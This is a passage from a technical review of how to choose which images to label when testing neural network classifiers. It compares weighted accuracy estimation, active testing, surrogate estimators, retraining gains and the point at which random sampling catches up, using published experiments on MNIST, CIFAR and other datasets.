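Weighting works best when errors are rare and the classifier is unsure about most of them. Suppose 95% of the images in a pool each have a 0.01% chance of error and the other 5% each have a 19% chance, for an overall error rate of just under 1%. The square-root rule is then about 11 times as efficient as random sampling. On CIFAR-10, the errors are spread over many more images, so there is less to gain from concentrating labels.

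The gain disappears if the classifier makes too many confident errors. If it gets 0.5% of the "safe" images wrong instead of 0.01%, the square-root rule is slightly less efficient than random sampling.

Under the square-root rule, a misprediction on a safe image has a weight of 3.1, so with 100 labels it raises the estimated error rate by 3.1 percentage points. If the tester had drawn images in proportion to the error probability, the weight would be 96, and a single such error would raise the estimate by 96 points.

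Until the sample includes an error with a large weight, a standard error calculated from it will be far too small.

### The DeepSample family

Guerriero and colleagues compared eight sampling techniques in DeepSample, including random sampling, CES and five new ones. Most use an auxiliary variable, a score available before labelling. The researchers tried DSA, one minus the largest class probability, and LSA, which measures how rare an image's activations are compared with the training data.

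The simplest new technique, SUPS, draws images with probability proportional to the score and corrects for the uneven sampling with the weighted estimate above. With class probabilities as the score, it should estimate accuracy no better than random sampling but find many more mispredictions. The results mostly fit that prediction. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, SUPS estimated accuracy about as well as random sampling. The table shows how many mispredictions each technique found with 200 labels, averaged over 30 runs on each of three networks.

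| Technique | How it chooses | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Uniformly | 14.6 | 57.3 |
| SSRS | Strata of similar scores, uniformly within each | 38.4 | 78.7 |
| SUPS | In proportion to the score | 69.8 | 106.9 |
| DeepEST | Mixes random draws with draws guided by the score | 80.5 | 108.7 |

SUPS therefore suits a tester who wants both to find mispredictions and to estimate accuracy on MNIST, because it finds nearly five times as many mispredictions without making the accuracy estimate noticeably worse. This didn't hold on CIFAR-100, where the networks are much less accurate. Random sampling and the techniques that use the score only to form strata estimated accuracy best on that dataset. On one CIFAR-100 network, SUPS had a larger estimation error with 800 labels than with 50, which suggests that a few heavily weighted mispredictions dominated the estimate.

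SSRS was the most reliable new technique for estimating accuracy. It ranked among the top three in 22 of the 24 comparisons that Guerriero and colleagues made across tasks, budgets and scores. It groups the pool into ten strata with K-means and uses the spread of the scores within each stratum for optimum allocation, because the error rates are unknown.

The spread of the scores is a poor substitute for the variance of the errors. If every image in a stratum has a score of exactly 0.5, the spread is zero and the stratum would get no labels, although its outcomes are the hardest to predict. It would probably work better to calculate √(s(1 − s)) from each stratum's average score s and use that in the optimum allocation formula.

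Another technique, 2-UPS, picks a stratum with probability proportional to its total score, then picks an image uniformly within it. It produced very inaccurate estimates whenever it drew a confident misprediction. Guerriero and colleagues give the same explanation, that the budget is too small to balance the image's weight. On some networks its median error was similar to that of the other techniques, which shows how much a few bad runs contributed to its overall error.

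### DeepEST and its missing weights

Guerriero and colleagues had introduced DeepEST in 2021 to find mispredictions and estimate accuracy with the same labels. It works in three steps:

1. Draw one image at random.
2. For each further draw, use the scores with probability r, and otherwise draw at random from the images that remain.
3. When using the scores, ignore images below a threshold and favour the rest according to their scores.

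The published formula for the third step sums the weights between the candidate and each image already chosen. In the DeepSample paper, that weight depends only on the candidate's own score, so the sum favours the same candidates whichever images were chosen earlier.

After each draw, DeepEST estimates the total number of mispredictions in the pool as

errors already found + z_i / q_i,

where q_i is the chance that image i had in that draw. The second term is on average equal to the number of errors not yet found, so each of these estimates is unbiased. DeepEST averages them over all n draws and divides by N.

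The random draws in step 2 prevent bias in the estimate, but they don't make it stable. Suppose r is 0.8, the pool holds 10,000 images and the budget is 100 labels. A confident image below the threshold can only be selected in the random part, so its chance at the 50th draw is about 1 in 50,000. If it is drawn and mispredicted, it raises the final estimated error rate by about 5 percentage points, five times as much as in random sampling. DeepEST's estimates were significantly worse than those of most other techniques on MNIST, as Guerriero and colleagues had expected from a method designed mainly to find errors.

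They were still much better than the average error of 22.7 points reported by Zhang and colleagues, who mention no weights and appear to have scored DeepEST without them.

In DeepSample's MNIST counts, 40% of the images that DeepEST selected were mispredictions, while the networks got 7.2% of the pool wrong on average. Without weights, the estimate would be off by 33 points. The same calculation gives 26 points on CIFAR-10. The 22.7 average covers a different mix of pools and is in line with unweighted DeepEST, so it almost certainly measures how many errors the method selects, not how well it estimates accuracy.

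*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* has since carried DeepEST and most of the DeepSample techniques over to language models for code.

### Active testing

The basic weights, 1/(N q_i), assume that the tester can draw an image twice. Active testing, like DeepEST, never draws an image twice, and Kossen and colleagues correct for this with a formula that Farquhar and colleagues had developed for training data. For the m-th of n labelled images, the weight is

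v_m = 1 + (N − n)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1),

where q_m is the chance that the image had among the N − m + 1 images still unlabelled. The estimated error rate is the average of v_m × z_m.

If the draw is uniform, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. In a pool of 10,000 with 100 labels, an image with ten times the uniform chance of being drawn first gets a weight of 0.11, and one with half the uniform chance gets 1.99. If the tester labels the entire pool, the factor N − n is zero, every weight is 1, and the estimate equals the true error rate, which the ordinary weights don't guarantee. Kossen and colleagues also keep every image's chance above about a fifth of the uniform chance, so the weights don't grow much beyond five.

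To estimate accuracy, active testing samples images in proportion to the probability that the classifier's prediction is wrong, as estimated by the surrogate (the second model). Kossen and colleagues call sampling by expected loss the best possible method. That is true if the surrogate identifies wrong predictions with certainty. Otherwise, according to the variance formula above, it is better to sample in proportion to the square root of that probability.

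In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the classifier was a ResNet-18 with 92% to 93% accuracy, and the surrogate was an ensemble of five similar networks, trained once on the training data. For budgets up to 200 labels, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling to estimate the classifier's loss equally well, and the saving was similar for estimating accuracy. On CIFAR-100, active testing needed about half as many labels as random sampling.

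The small pools probably contributed to these gains. Each contained 1,000 images drawn at random from the test set, with only about 75 errors on CIFAR-10. After 100 labels, active testing may already have found a large share of those errors, leaving less uncertainty about the rest. In a pool of 10,000, 100 labels would reveal only a small share of the errors.

Kossen and colleagues also compared median squared errors, which hide occasional large errors. *Active Surrogate Estimators*, a later paper by the same group, reports that the weighted estimate, when judged by the mean instead, sometimes had high variance on CIFAR-10. This happened when the surrogate predicted a low chance of error for an image that the classifier got wrong.

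The quality of the estimates depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. In another experiment, Kossen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only 250 Fashion-MNIST images and used the model's own uncertainty to choose which images to label. The estimates were worse than with random sampling. A random forest, a far simpler model, was the best surrogate they tried. It didn't need to be more accurate than the classifier, because it made different mistakes and could therefore flag some of the classifier's confident errors.

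### Predicting the missing labels

A surrogate can also replace the weighted estimate. In *ALT-MAS*, Ha, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained a Bayesian neural network on the labels collected so far. This kind of network gives a range of plausible predictions instead of one. They used it to fill in the missing labels on MNIST and calculated the classifier's accuracy from the completed set.

Labelling randomly chosen inputs worked very well for an MNIST classifier with 92.8% accuracy and badly for a classifier trained on pictures of clothes. Much of that difference arises because Ha and colleagues measured error relative to true accuracy. With 100 randomly chosen inputs, the standard error is about 3% of the true accuracy for the MNIST classifier, but it would be 30% for a classifier with 10% accuracy. They repeated each experiment only three times, so the comparison is weak evidence about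 small gains.

Active surrogate estimators apply the same idea to the loss. The surrogate predicts how likely the classifier is to be wrong on each image in the pool, and the estimated error rate is the average of these predictions. The labels serve only to improve the surrogate. There are no weights, so a confident misprediction can't produce a huge one, but the estimate is no longer unbiased. If the surrogate fails on the same kinds of images as the classifier, the estimate will be wrong, and labelling more images won't necessarily correct it.

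In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST with 1 to 50 labels, these estimates of accuracy beat both random sampling and active testing. The researchers used 1,000 random test sets and never retrained the surrogate, so the estimate used no test labels. Random sampling is imprecise with so few labels, and even with 50, its estimate of the CIFAR-10 classifier's 91% accuracy has a standard error of 4 points. With enough labels, random sampling would overtake the surrogate's estimate, which stays fixed as labels are added.

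The results were different when the classifier was trained without any sevens and tested on a pool that contained them in the usual proportion. With a surrogate trained once on the same data, neither active testing nor the surrogate estimate beat random sampling. When the surrogate was retrained on the new labels, the surrogate estimate did much better than both active testing and random sampling. It selected mostly sevens at first and then moved on to other digits, whereas the selection rule that active testing depends on kept favouring sevens after the surrogate had learned how the classifier handled them.

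## Do chosen images improve a retrained model more than random ones?

Once a tester has paid for labels, the labelled images can also serve as training data. A retraining experiment has five steps:

1. The selection method picks n images from the pool.
2. A person labels them.
3. The experimenter adds them to the original training set.
4. The network trains again on the enlarged set.
5. The experimenter compares its accuracy before and after, on images it has not trained on.

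Measuring accuracy on the whole pool instead inflates the gain, because the pool includes the images used for retraining. When Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained their 12-layer CIFAR-10 network on all 10,000 pool images, its accuracy on those images rose by 16.4 points to 99.3%, which reflects memorisation more than learning. The inflation is smaller with a few hundred chosen images, but it favours methods that find errors. If 180 of 300 chosen images are mispredictions, learning those 180 alone adds 1.8 points. A random 300 would contain about 51 mispredictions and add 0.5 points.

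### The DeepGD experiment

Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained their networks on 300 images chosen either by DeepGD, which searches for sets that are both uncertain and varied, or by one of three other methods. To reduce the inflation, they also measured accuracy on a set generated by shearing, rotating, zooming, blurring and changing the brightness of every pool image. The table shows the gains on that set in percentage points.

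| Network | MaxP | Gini score | ATS | DeepGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 5.35 | 5.12 | 4.62 | 6.85 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 4.12 | 3.45 | 5.97 | 6.18 |
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 13.18 | 13.24 | 13.19 | 14.76 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 13.02 | 12.92 | 13.08 | 15.82 |

DeepGD had the largest gain on all six networks tested. But the generated set includes five altered copies of each of the 300 training images, or 3% of the total, so the measured gains are still somewhat inflated. On the original CIFAR-10 pool, DeepGD beat MaxP by 0.01 points with the 12-layer network.

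The experiment didn't include retraining on random images, so it can't show whether any of the four methods beats choosing 300 images at random. It also didn't test longer training without new images, which matters because some of the networks were undertrained. On the original MNIST pool, LeNet-1 gained 11.10 points from DeepGD's 300 images and the same from all 10,000. The 300 images make the training set only 0.5% larger, so most of the gain on MNIST probably came from further training on the 60,000 images the network already had.

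### Experiments with a random arm

Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, used a cleaner design. They split each test set into one part for selecting images and another for measuring accuracy, and repeated the experiment with 100 separately trained networks. Each method chose 20% of the images in the selection part, probably about 1,000, which is more than most testers could label. The table gives accuracy after retraining on random images and each method's gain or loss in points relative to it.

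| Test images | Before retraining | Random images | Gini score | DSA | k-multisection coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.15% | 99.15% | +0.07 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| MNIST, half corrupted | 93.68% | 95.52% | +0.89 | +0.80 | −1.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.16% | 69.42% | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, half corrupted | 64.74% | 65.66% | +0.57 | +0.38 | −0.02 |

On ordinary images, the choice of images made almost no difference. On the corrupted sets, choosing by Gini score produced a gain about 50% larger than random selection did on MNIST and about 60% larger on CIFAR-10. These advantages were real but less than a percentage point on each dataset. On corrupted MNIST, k-multisection coverage left the network no better than before retraining. One version of neuron boundary coverage, which looks for neuron outputs outside the range seen in training, raised accuracy there by 0.8 points,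 but random images raised it by 1.8. Weiss and Tonella point out that this method would have looked successful without the comparison to random selection.

Zhang and colleagues also included random sampling in their comparison, using 50 to 200 labels. On ordinary pools and mild shifts, the gains from retraining were mostly small and sometimes negative, and the methods barely differed. They attribute this to networks that already fitted the data. On the MNIST pool in which half the images were attacked, random sampling gained 38.3 points. Over all 30 settings, k-multisection coverage gained an average of 4.29 points and random sampling 4.04.

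DSA was the worst method, losing an average of 0.28 points over the 22 classification settings. The loss comes from two pools of Android apps, where it lost 23 and 28 points. Without those pools, it gained a little over 2 points on average, still well below random sampling. For the Android apps, Zhang and colleagues retrained the network on the chosen apps alone, because that usually worked better than adding them to the old training data. A network trained only on a small set of apps it misclassifies can easily become less accurate on the rest.

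### Gains measured on different images

The Gini score also did about half a point worse than random sampling on each of the three ordinary MNIST networks. This seems to contradict Weiss and Tonella, probably because Zhang and colleagues measured the gain only on the images left in the pool after selection, which were different for each method.

Selecting images by Gini score removes many mispredicted ones from the pool, so fewer errors remain for retraining to correct. The table shows estimated error rates on the remaining images, based on the published counts of mispredictions and averaged over the four budgets.

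| Network | Method | Error rate before | Gain | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | Random | 5.14% | 3.94 | 1.20% |
| LeNet-1 | Gini score | 4.51% | 3.41 | 1.10% |
| LeNet-4 | Random | 3.21% | 2.60 | 0.61% |
| LeNet-4 | Gini score | 2.62% | 2.04 | 0.58% |
| LeNet-5 | Random | 1.33% | 0.96 | 0.37% |
| LeNet-5 | Gini score | 0.82% | 0.45 | 0.37% |

The final error rates are almost the same, so the smaller gain is not evidence against retraining on uncertain images. The two retrained networks may still not be equally good, because the images left after Gini selection are easier. Testing every method on the same separate set of images would show whether they are.

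The MNIST gains are also suspiciously large. Adding about 125 random images to the 60,000 training images removed three quarters of LeNet-1's errors. As with DeepGD, much of the gain probably comes from the extra training rather than the new images, which would also explain why the methods' results are so similar.

### Diversity as the budget grows

In these results, diversity helped more as the labelling budget grew. The standard-deviation measure of diversity had the lowest average gain of all the methods at 50 labels (0.89 points) and the highest at 200 (4.76 points). Geometric diversity also moved up the ranking, while the uncertainty and coverage measures moved down. Zhang and colleagues explain that a larger diverse set represents more of the feature space, and they advise testers with a large budget to retrain on diverse images.

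The Android apps make that hard to interpret too. Standard deviation lost about 14 points on each of the two pools where DSA failed. If most of that loss came at the smallest budget, recovering from it could explain most of the rise, and we could learn little about images from the result. Over the other 28 settings, standard deviation averaged about 4.5 points and random sampling 4.3.

The trend also did not continue in the one setting, film reviews, that Zhang and colleagues extended to between 500 and 1,000 labels. Standard deviation gained only 1.4 points there, compared with 4.5 for random sampling and 4.9 for geometric diversity.

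### Choosing labels to train a model

Active learning is the study of which data to label for training. It usually starts with few labels or none, whereas a tester starts with a finished classifier.

*Classification-risk-optimal label acquisition* (Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan, September 2026) tracked a small model as it received more labels. The model predicts one of six types of land cover from four satellite measurements per point, not from photographs. It uses quadratic discriminant analysis, which describes each class by a bell-shaped distribution. It started with labels for 222 of the 4,435 training points, chosen at random, and each method then chose which other points to label.

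Their own rule rests on the observation that two equally uncertain points can be worth different amounts. For n training points, the expected error above the lowest achievable rate is approximately

tr(H I⁻¹) / (2n),

where I is the information the data and chosen labels supply about the model's parameters, and H measures how strongly an error in each parameter distorts the boundaries between classes. The rule picks the labels that make this quantity smallest. The table shows error rates on 2,000 test points, averaged over 50 runs.

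| Method | 10% labelled | 20% labelled | 30% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.51% | 16.16% | 15.64% |
| Entropy | 17.10% | 15.71% | 15.68% |
| Margin | 17.25% | 15.63% | 15.64% |
| Their rule | 17.47% | 15.68% | 15.66% |

At a labelling budget of 10%, all the targeted methods clearly beat random sampling. At 20%, they were nearly equal to one another and still beat random sampling by about half a point. By 30%, random sampling had caught up, but it was the best method only on balanced error, which counts every class equally (19.2%, against 19.5% for the others).

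The targeted methods stopped improving at about 15.6%, and random sampling reached the same level later. This simple model has only 89 parameters to estimate, so extra labels soon add little. But in the paper's simulations with artificial data, random sampling was still the worst method at 30%, though by less than 0.15 points.

### Very few labels

Uncertainty sampling can also do worse than random sampling when a model has hardly any labels. In *Active Learning on a Budget*, Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) used CIFAR-10 to test whether this "cold start" problem arises because a network trained on ten images can't judge its own uncertainty well, as older explanations held. They trained a second network on the entire labelled training set and used its far more reliable uncertainty to choose images for a network starting with ten labels. The results were even worse than with ordinary uncertainty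 sampling, so uncertain images are the wrong ones to label at that stage.

Their theory explains why. Suppose 80% of the data is easy to learn and 20% is hard, with

error = 0.8 × e^(−a) + 0.2 × e^(−0.1b),

where a and b are the amounts of labelled data from the easy and hard parts. One more unit of easy data reduces the error at a rate of 0.8 × e^(−a), and one more unit of hard data at 0.02 × e^(−0.1b). If the total so far is 1 unit, split 80 to 20 as in a random sample, easy data is worth 18 times as much as hard data. At 10 units, hard data is worth 61 times as much. The two are equal at about 4.7 units. The units are arbitrary, and a real classifier's switching point depends on the task.

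Hacohen and colleagues therefore built a method for the early stage, TypiClust, which looks for typical images:

1. Train a network on the unlabelled images to obtain a feature space.
2. Divide the images into as many clusters as there will be labelled images in total.
3. From the largest clusters that contain no labelled image, choose the image closest on average to its 20 nearest neighbours.

TypiClust groups images into clusters and picks a typical image from each. With 1 to 10 labels per class in each round, it clearly beat random sampling on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and subsets of ImageNet, while seven other selection methods matched random sampling or did worse. Picking a random image from each cluster, or typical images without clustering, gave lower accuracy than the full method. Spreading images out therefore helps at these budgets if the chosen images are also typical, but geometric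 diversity can favour atypical ones.

Later work has tried to identify or bridge the two stages. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) compares a strategy of each kind with random sampling to decide which to use. Uncertainty Herding, which *CÆNL* (2026) describes, favours uncertain images that also represent many others. *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026) likewise assigns coverage of the feature space to low and middle budgets and uncertainty mostly to larger ones.

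Even with more labels, choosing examples by uncertainty doesn't always beat choosing them at random. *probly* (2026) compared uncertainty methods with random selection using the same model. On tabular data, most of them failed to beat a plain model trained on random examples. On CIFAR-10, most of the strongest methods' lead came from combining several networks, which made better predictions even when trained on random images.

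A tester's classifier has usually trained on tens of thousands of images, so it is far past the cold start even if the tester can label only 100 more. For ordinary images, the theory therefore favours choosing uncertain ones. The small gains that Weiss and Tonella measured fit this theory. A pool full of a kind of image the classifier has no labels for may be closer to a cold start. In the attacked MNIST pool, a random sample of 125 images contains about 62 attacked ones. DSA chose only mispredicted images from this pool and gained 37.0 points, slightly less than the 38.3 points from random sampling.

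## When does the advantage disappear as more images are labelled?

In the retraining experiments, diverse sets improved relative to random ones as the budget grew. For finding errors and estimating accuracy, the advantage over random sampling usually shrinks as more images are labelled. A method that finds four times as many faults as random sampling with 100 labels may find only twice as many with 500, and an accuracy estimate that is better than random sampling's at small budgets can be worse at larger ones.

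When the advantage disappears depends on whether the tester measures it as a relative gain, such as four times as many faults, or an absolute gain, such as 45 more faults. The relative gain can halve while the absolute gain grows.

### The pool runs out of errors

In a pool of N images with M mispredictions, random sampling finds nM/N of them on average with n labels. A perfect selector finds n, until it has found all M. The largest possible relative gain is therefore

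N/M while n ≤ M, and N/n once n is larger than M.

The table shows this limit for the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network (M = 1,707) and the accurate MNIST LeNet-5 (M = 132), each with a pool of 10,000 images. The extra mispredictions are how many more a perfect selector finds than random sampling does.

| Labels | CIFAR-10: largest ratio | CIFAR-10: extra mispredictions | MNIST: largest ratio | MNIST: extra mispredictions |
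|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 | 83 | 76 | 99 |
| 200 | 5.9 | 166 | 50 | 129 |
| 500 | 5.9 | 415 | 20 | 125 |
| 2,000 | 5.0 | 1,366 | 5.0 | 106 |
| 5,000 | 2.0 | 854 | 2.0 | 66 |

On MNIST the ratio starts to fall after 132 labels, well within a small budget. On CIFAR-10 it stays at 5.9 until the tester has labelled 1,707 images. The absolute gain peaks at n = M, then falls to zero as n approaches N.

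Real selectors pick some correctly classified images, so their lead over random sampling stops growing earlier than a perfect selector's would. The lead, counted in mispredictions found, grows as long as the next image selected is more likely to be a misprediction than a random one. On CIFAR-10, that chance must be above 17%. On the more accurate LeNet-5, it only has to be above 1.3%, so a selector still adds to its lead when 1 in 20 of its picks is a misprediction.

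In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the advantage persisted at larger budgets because errors were plentiful. They tested a film-review classifier with 87.57% accuracy on a pool of 25,000 reviews, first with 50 to 200 labels and then with 500 to 1,000. The pool holds about 3,100 mispredictions, far more than 1,000 labels could find. Selection by Gini score found 63 mispredictions on average at the smaller budgets and 356 at the larger ones, where the formula for random sampling gives 15.5 and 93. The ratio fell only slightly, from 4.0 to 3.8, while the absolute gain rose from about 47 to 263 mispredictions.

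### Random sampling catches up on distinct faults

Distinct faults run out sooner than mispredictions, because there are fewer of them. If each fault covers a share q of the pool, random sampling with n labels finds

expected faults found = the sum over all faults of 1 − (1 − q)^n.

This is the earlier cluster formula written in terms of shares, and it treats the draws as independent. For small n, labelling finds new faults at a nearly constant rate. The rate falls noticeably once n is comparable to 1/q, because later labels increasingly reveal faults already found.

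The 12-layer CIFAR-10 network has 187 known faults. If they were equal in size, each would cover about 0.09% of the pool, and the formula would give 16 faults for 100 labels, 44 for 300 and 67 for 500. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found 14, 41 and 62, which is slightly fewer because the faults differ in size.

| Labels | Most faults any set could find | Random: faults | DeepGD: faults | Random: fault detection rate | DeepGD: fault detection rate | Ratio | Extra faults |
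|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 14 | 59 | 14% | 59% | 4.2 | 45 |
| 300 | 187 | 41 | 107 | 22% | 57% | 2.6 | 66 |
| 500 | 187 | 62 | 131.5 | 33% | 70% | 2.1 | 70 |

The paper's appendix lists 109.6 faults for DeepGD at 300 labels, but this doesn't match the published rate of 57%, so the table uses the number calculated from that rate.

DeepGD's rate fell from 59% to 57% between 100 and 300 labels, even though it found nearly twice as many faults, because the rate's denominator (second column) rose from 100 to 187. The changing denominator also distorts the gap between the methods, which shrank from 45 to 35 percentage points and then widened slightly to 37, while the number of extra faults grew throughout. The ratio of the two methods' rates is unaffected, because both have the same denominator at any one budget.

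The ratio falls mostly because the highest possible ratio falls as more images are labelled. A perfect set would find 7.1 times as many faults as random sampling with 100 labels, but only 3.0 times as many with 500. DeepGD achieved about half of the possible absolute gain at all three budgets, so it didn't get worse at selecting images.

When the budget rose from 100 to 300 labels, DeepGD found about 48 more faults and random sampling found 27 more. From 300 to 500 labels, they found 25 and 21 more, so random sampling found almost as many faults as DeepGD with the last 200 labels.

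The same thing happened at different speeds on the other networks.

| Dataset and network | Known faults | Ratio at 100, 300 and 500 labels | Extra faults at 100, 300 and 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 12-layer network | 187 | 4.2, 2.6, 2.1 | 45, 66, 70 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 177 | 5.2, 3.1, 2.7 | 46, 71, 82 |
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 137 | 3.5, 2.2, 2.0 | 30, 40, 45 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 85 | 3.1, 2.7, 2.0 | 23, 34, 31 |
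| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-4 | 141 | 3.9, 3.1, 2.6 | 29, 51, 61 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 147 | 4.3, 3.6, 3.0 | 36, 66, 77 |

DeepGD's absolute gain over random sampling falls with more labels only for the MNIST LeNet-5. This model has the fewest known faults, and with 500 labels DeepGD had already found 63 of the 85. Random sampling had found 32, so it had more left to find.

A method can save more labels even as its ratio falls. On the 12-layer network, DeepGD saves about 375 labels at a budget of 100. At a budget of 500 it saves at least 800, because random sampling would need at least 1,300 labels to match its result, even if all the faults were the same size.

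The faults that random sampling still misses after 500 labels are mostly small. By then, it has a 92% chance of finding a fault that affects 50 images in a pool of 10,000, but only a 14% chance of finding one that affects three. It would need about 2,300 labels for an even chance of finding the smaller fault. Whether that matters depends on the application, since such a rare fault may be negligible or may cause an accident.

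The part of DeepGD's lead that comes from variety is small at all three budgets. Averaged over the six networks, DeepGD found 3.0 more faults than MaxP with 100 labels and 3.5 more with 300 and with 500. The total it found more than doubled over that range, so its relative lead over MaxP fell from about 7% to 3%.

Some weaker methods lost their lead as more images were labelled. On the 12-layer network, one version of neuron coverage found 21 faults with 100 labels, against 14 for random sampling. With 500 labels, it found 64 against 62. Its lead at 100 labels may have been luck, because the same version found slightly fewer faults than random sampling on ResNet20 with 100 labels. K-multisection neuron coverage fell in Zhang and colleagues' ranking of methods by faults found as the budget rose from 50 to 200. They suggest that larger sets cover more neurons without necessarily covering more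 faults.

Zhang and colleagues' cluster counts can't show whether random sampling catches up in finding faults, because counts at different budgets aren't comparable. The 500 reviews with the highest Gini scores include the top 200, so with a fixed list of clusters, the number found could not fall as the budget grew. But the average fell from 3.0 at the smaller budgets to 2.3 at the larger ones, so they must have clustered each selected set separately.

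### Bias remains after random error has shrunk

In accuracy estimation, random sampling can overtake another method outright. The mean squared error of any estimate is the square of its bias plus its variance. Random sampling has no bias, so its mean squared error is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the error rate. A method with a fixed bias b and a variance per label of v has a mean squared error of b² + v/n. The two are equal when

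n = (p(1 − p) − v) / b².

A biased method does best when v is zero, so random sampling overtakes it at the latest at about

n = p(1 − p) / b².

Suppose the classifier gets 10% of the pool wrong and the method's estimate of that error rate is always off by two percentage points. Random sampling is then equally accurate at n = 0.09/0.0004 = 225 labels. With 100 labels, random sampling has a standard error of 3 points, so the biased method is more accurate. With 900, random sampling has a standard error of 1 point, while the biased method is still off by 2. If the method's estimate also varies, with half the variance per label of random sampling, the two are equally accurate at about 112 labels.

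Because the formula squares the bias, a small increase in bias lowers the crossover sharply, from 225 labels to 36 when the bias rises to 5 points. Selecting by Gini score on the accurate LeNet-5 gives a bias of about 41 points, which puts the crossover below one label, so the method never estimates accuracy better than random sampling.

PACE had a bias of this kind on the film reviews, since its error stayed above 3 points at the larger budgets while random sampling's fell from 4.1 to 1.3. A bias of 3.2 points would put the crossover at a little over 100 labels. But PACE's apparent lead at the smaller budgets was probably luck, because random sampling should have averaged an error of about 2.6 points there.

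### Active testing on CIFAR-100

*Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (Zhu, Wu and Xu, 2026) gives the clearest example of a crossover on images. It compares random sampling with an active method on a ResNet-110 with 72.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100, running each method 100 times.

The active method is not the weighted one of Kossen and colleagues. It comes from Ji, Logan and colleagues (2020), in *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers*, and works as follows:

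1. Divide the pool into groups, for example by predicted class.
2. Give each group a starting estimate of its accuracy, called a prior, based on the classifier's own confidence.
3. Pick the group where another label should reduce the uncertainty most, and label a random image from it.
4. Update that group's estimate, and repeat from step 3 until the budget is spent.
5. Average the group estimates, weighted by group size.

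The table shows root mean squared errors in percentage points. The last two columns split the active method's error into its bias and the spread between runs. Zhu and colleagues don't report these two values, but they can be calculated from the errors and the published p-values, which depend on the ratio of bias to spread.

| Labels | Random sampling: error | Active method: error | Active method: bias | Active method: spread |
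|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 0.7 |
| 60 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| 80 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

The active method was ahead with 20 labels and clearly behind with 60 and 80. This fits the formula, which gives a crossover at 25 labels for a bias of 8.9 points and at 36 for a bias of 7.4. Almost all of the active method's error is bias. Its estimates vary little between runs because the labels hardly influence them.

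The prior explains why. In one of their examples, Ji and colleagues give each group's prior the weight of two labels. That is weak for a single group, but CIFAR-100 has 100 predicted classes, so the priors together would weigh as much as 200 labels. A tester with 20 labels can reach at most 20 classes, and the estimate for each of the others is the classifier's confidence. In a class with one label, that label counts for a third of the class estimate, or about a third of a point in the overall accuracy estimate. With these weights, the spread between runs should be about 0.7, 1.1 and 1.3 points at the three budgets, which almost exactly matches the table.

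With no labels, the method would have an error of about 9.5 points, slightly less than random sampling has with 20 labels, so its early advantage is little evidence of whether active selection helps.

Ji and colleagues assumed that weak priors would keep the bias small relative to the variance. They also designed the method mainly to estimate the accuracy of each group, rather than overall accuracy. A tester with a single label from a class knows very little about the accuracy on that class, so a rough prior helps a lot. Averaging over 100 classes cancels out random errors, but not the bias from a prior that is too optimistic for most of them.

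This bias shrinks slowly as labels accumulate, unlike the fixed bias in the formula. If the weights are right, it would still be about 2.7 points with 500 labels, compared with a standard error of 2.0 for random sampling.

On other image sets the active method stayed ahead for longer. On SVHN, which has only ten classes, its error was 2.5 points with 20 labels, 2.9 with 60 and 2.8 with 80, while random sampling's was 6.2, 3.9 and 3.3. On ImageNet the active method's error was 4.2 points with both 60 and 80 labels, while random sampling's was 4.9 and 4.6. The gap was narrowing on both image sets, and if the active method's error stayed the same, random sampling would match it after about 95 labels on ImageNet and 110 on SVHN.

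Zhu and colleagues argue that root mean squared error is a poor way to compare such methods, because a falling variance can hide a persistent bias. Significance tests have the opposite flaw, since they reject a nearly perfect estimate if its variance is small enough. The two criteria ranked the methods differently in 22 of 30 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues instead check whether a method's average estimate lies within a chosen tolerance of the true accuracy. This check is useful to researchers, who know the true accuracy, but testers can't run it.

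### Weighted estimates keep their relative advantage

A correctly weighted estimate is unbiased, so it has no such crossover with random sampling. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) notes that when both estimates are unbiased, any advantage must come from lower variance. Both variances are roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of labelled images, so their ratio stays roughly constant as more images are labelled.

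The efficiency factors that Marsigli and Lopez de Haro measured stayed near 8 for importance sampling on MNIST and near 1.6 for importance sampling stratified by brightness on CIFAR-10, whatever the budget.

The absolute gain still shrinks. The table shows typical errors on MNIST, in percentage points, for stratified importance sampling with the weaker exponent.

| Labels | Random sampling | Stratified importance sampling | Difference |
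|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 1,400 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The weighted estimate has about a third of random sampling's error at every budget. With 1,400 labels, however, random sampling is also accurate enough to distinguish a classifier with a 1% error rate from one with 2%, and the remaining advantage matters only to someone who needs to distinguish 1.0% from 1.2%.

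The relative advantage ends if the tester labels a large part of the pool, because the basic weights leave some error even when the whole pool is labelled and random sampling has none. By the finite-pool formula, random sampling would overtake a method that is nine times as efficient after about 8,900 of 10,000 labels, and one that is 1.6 times as efficient after about 3,750. The weights that Kossen and colleagues use avoid this problem.

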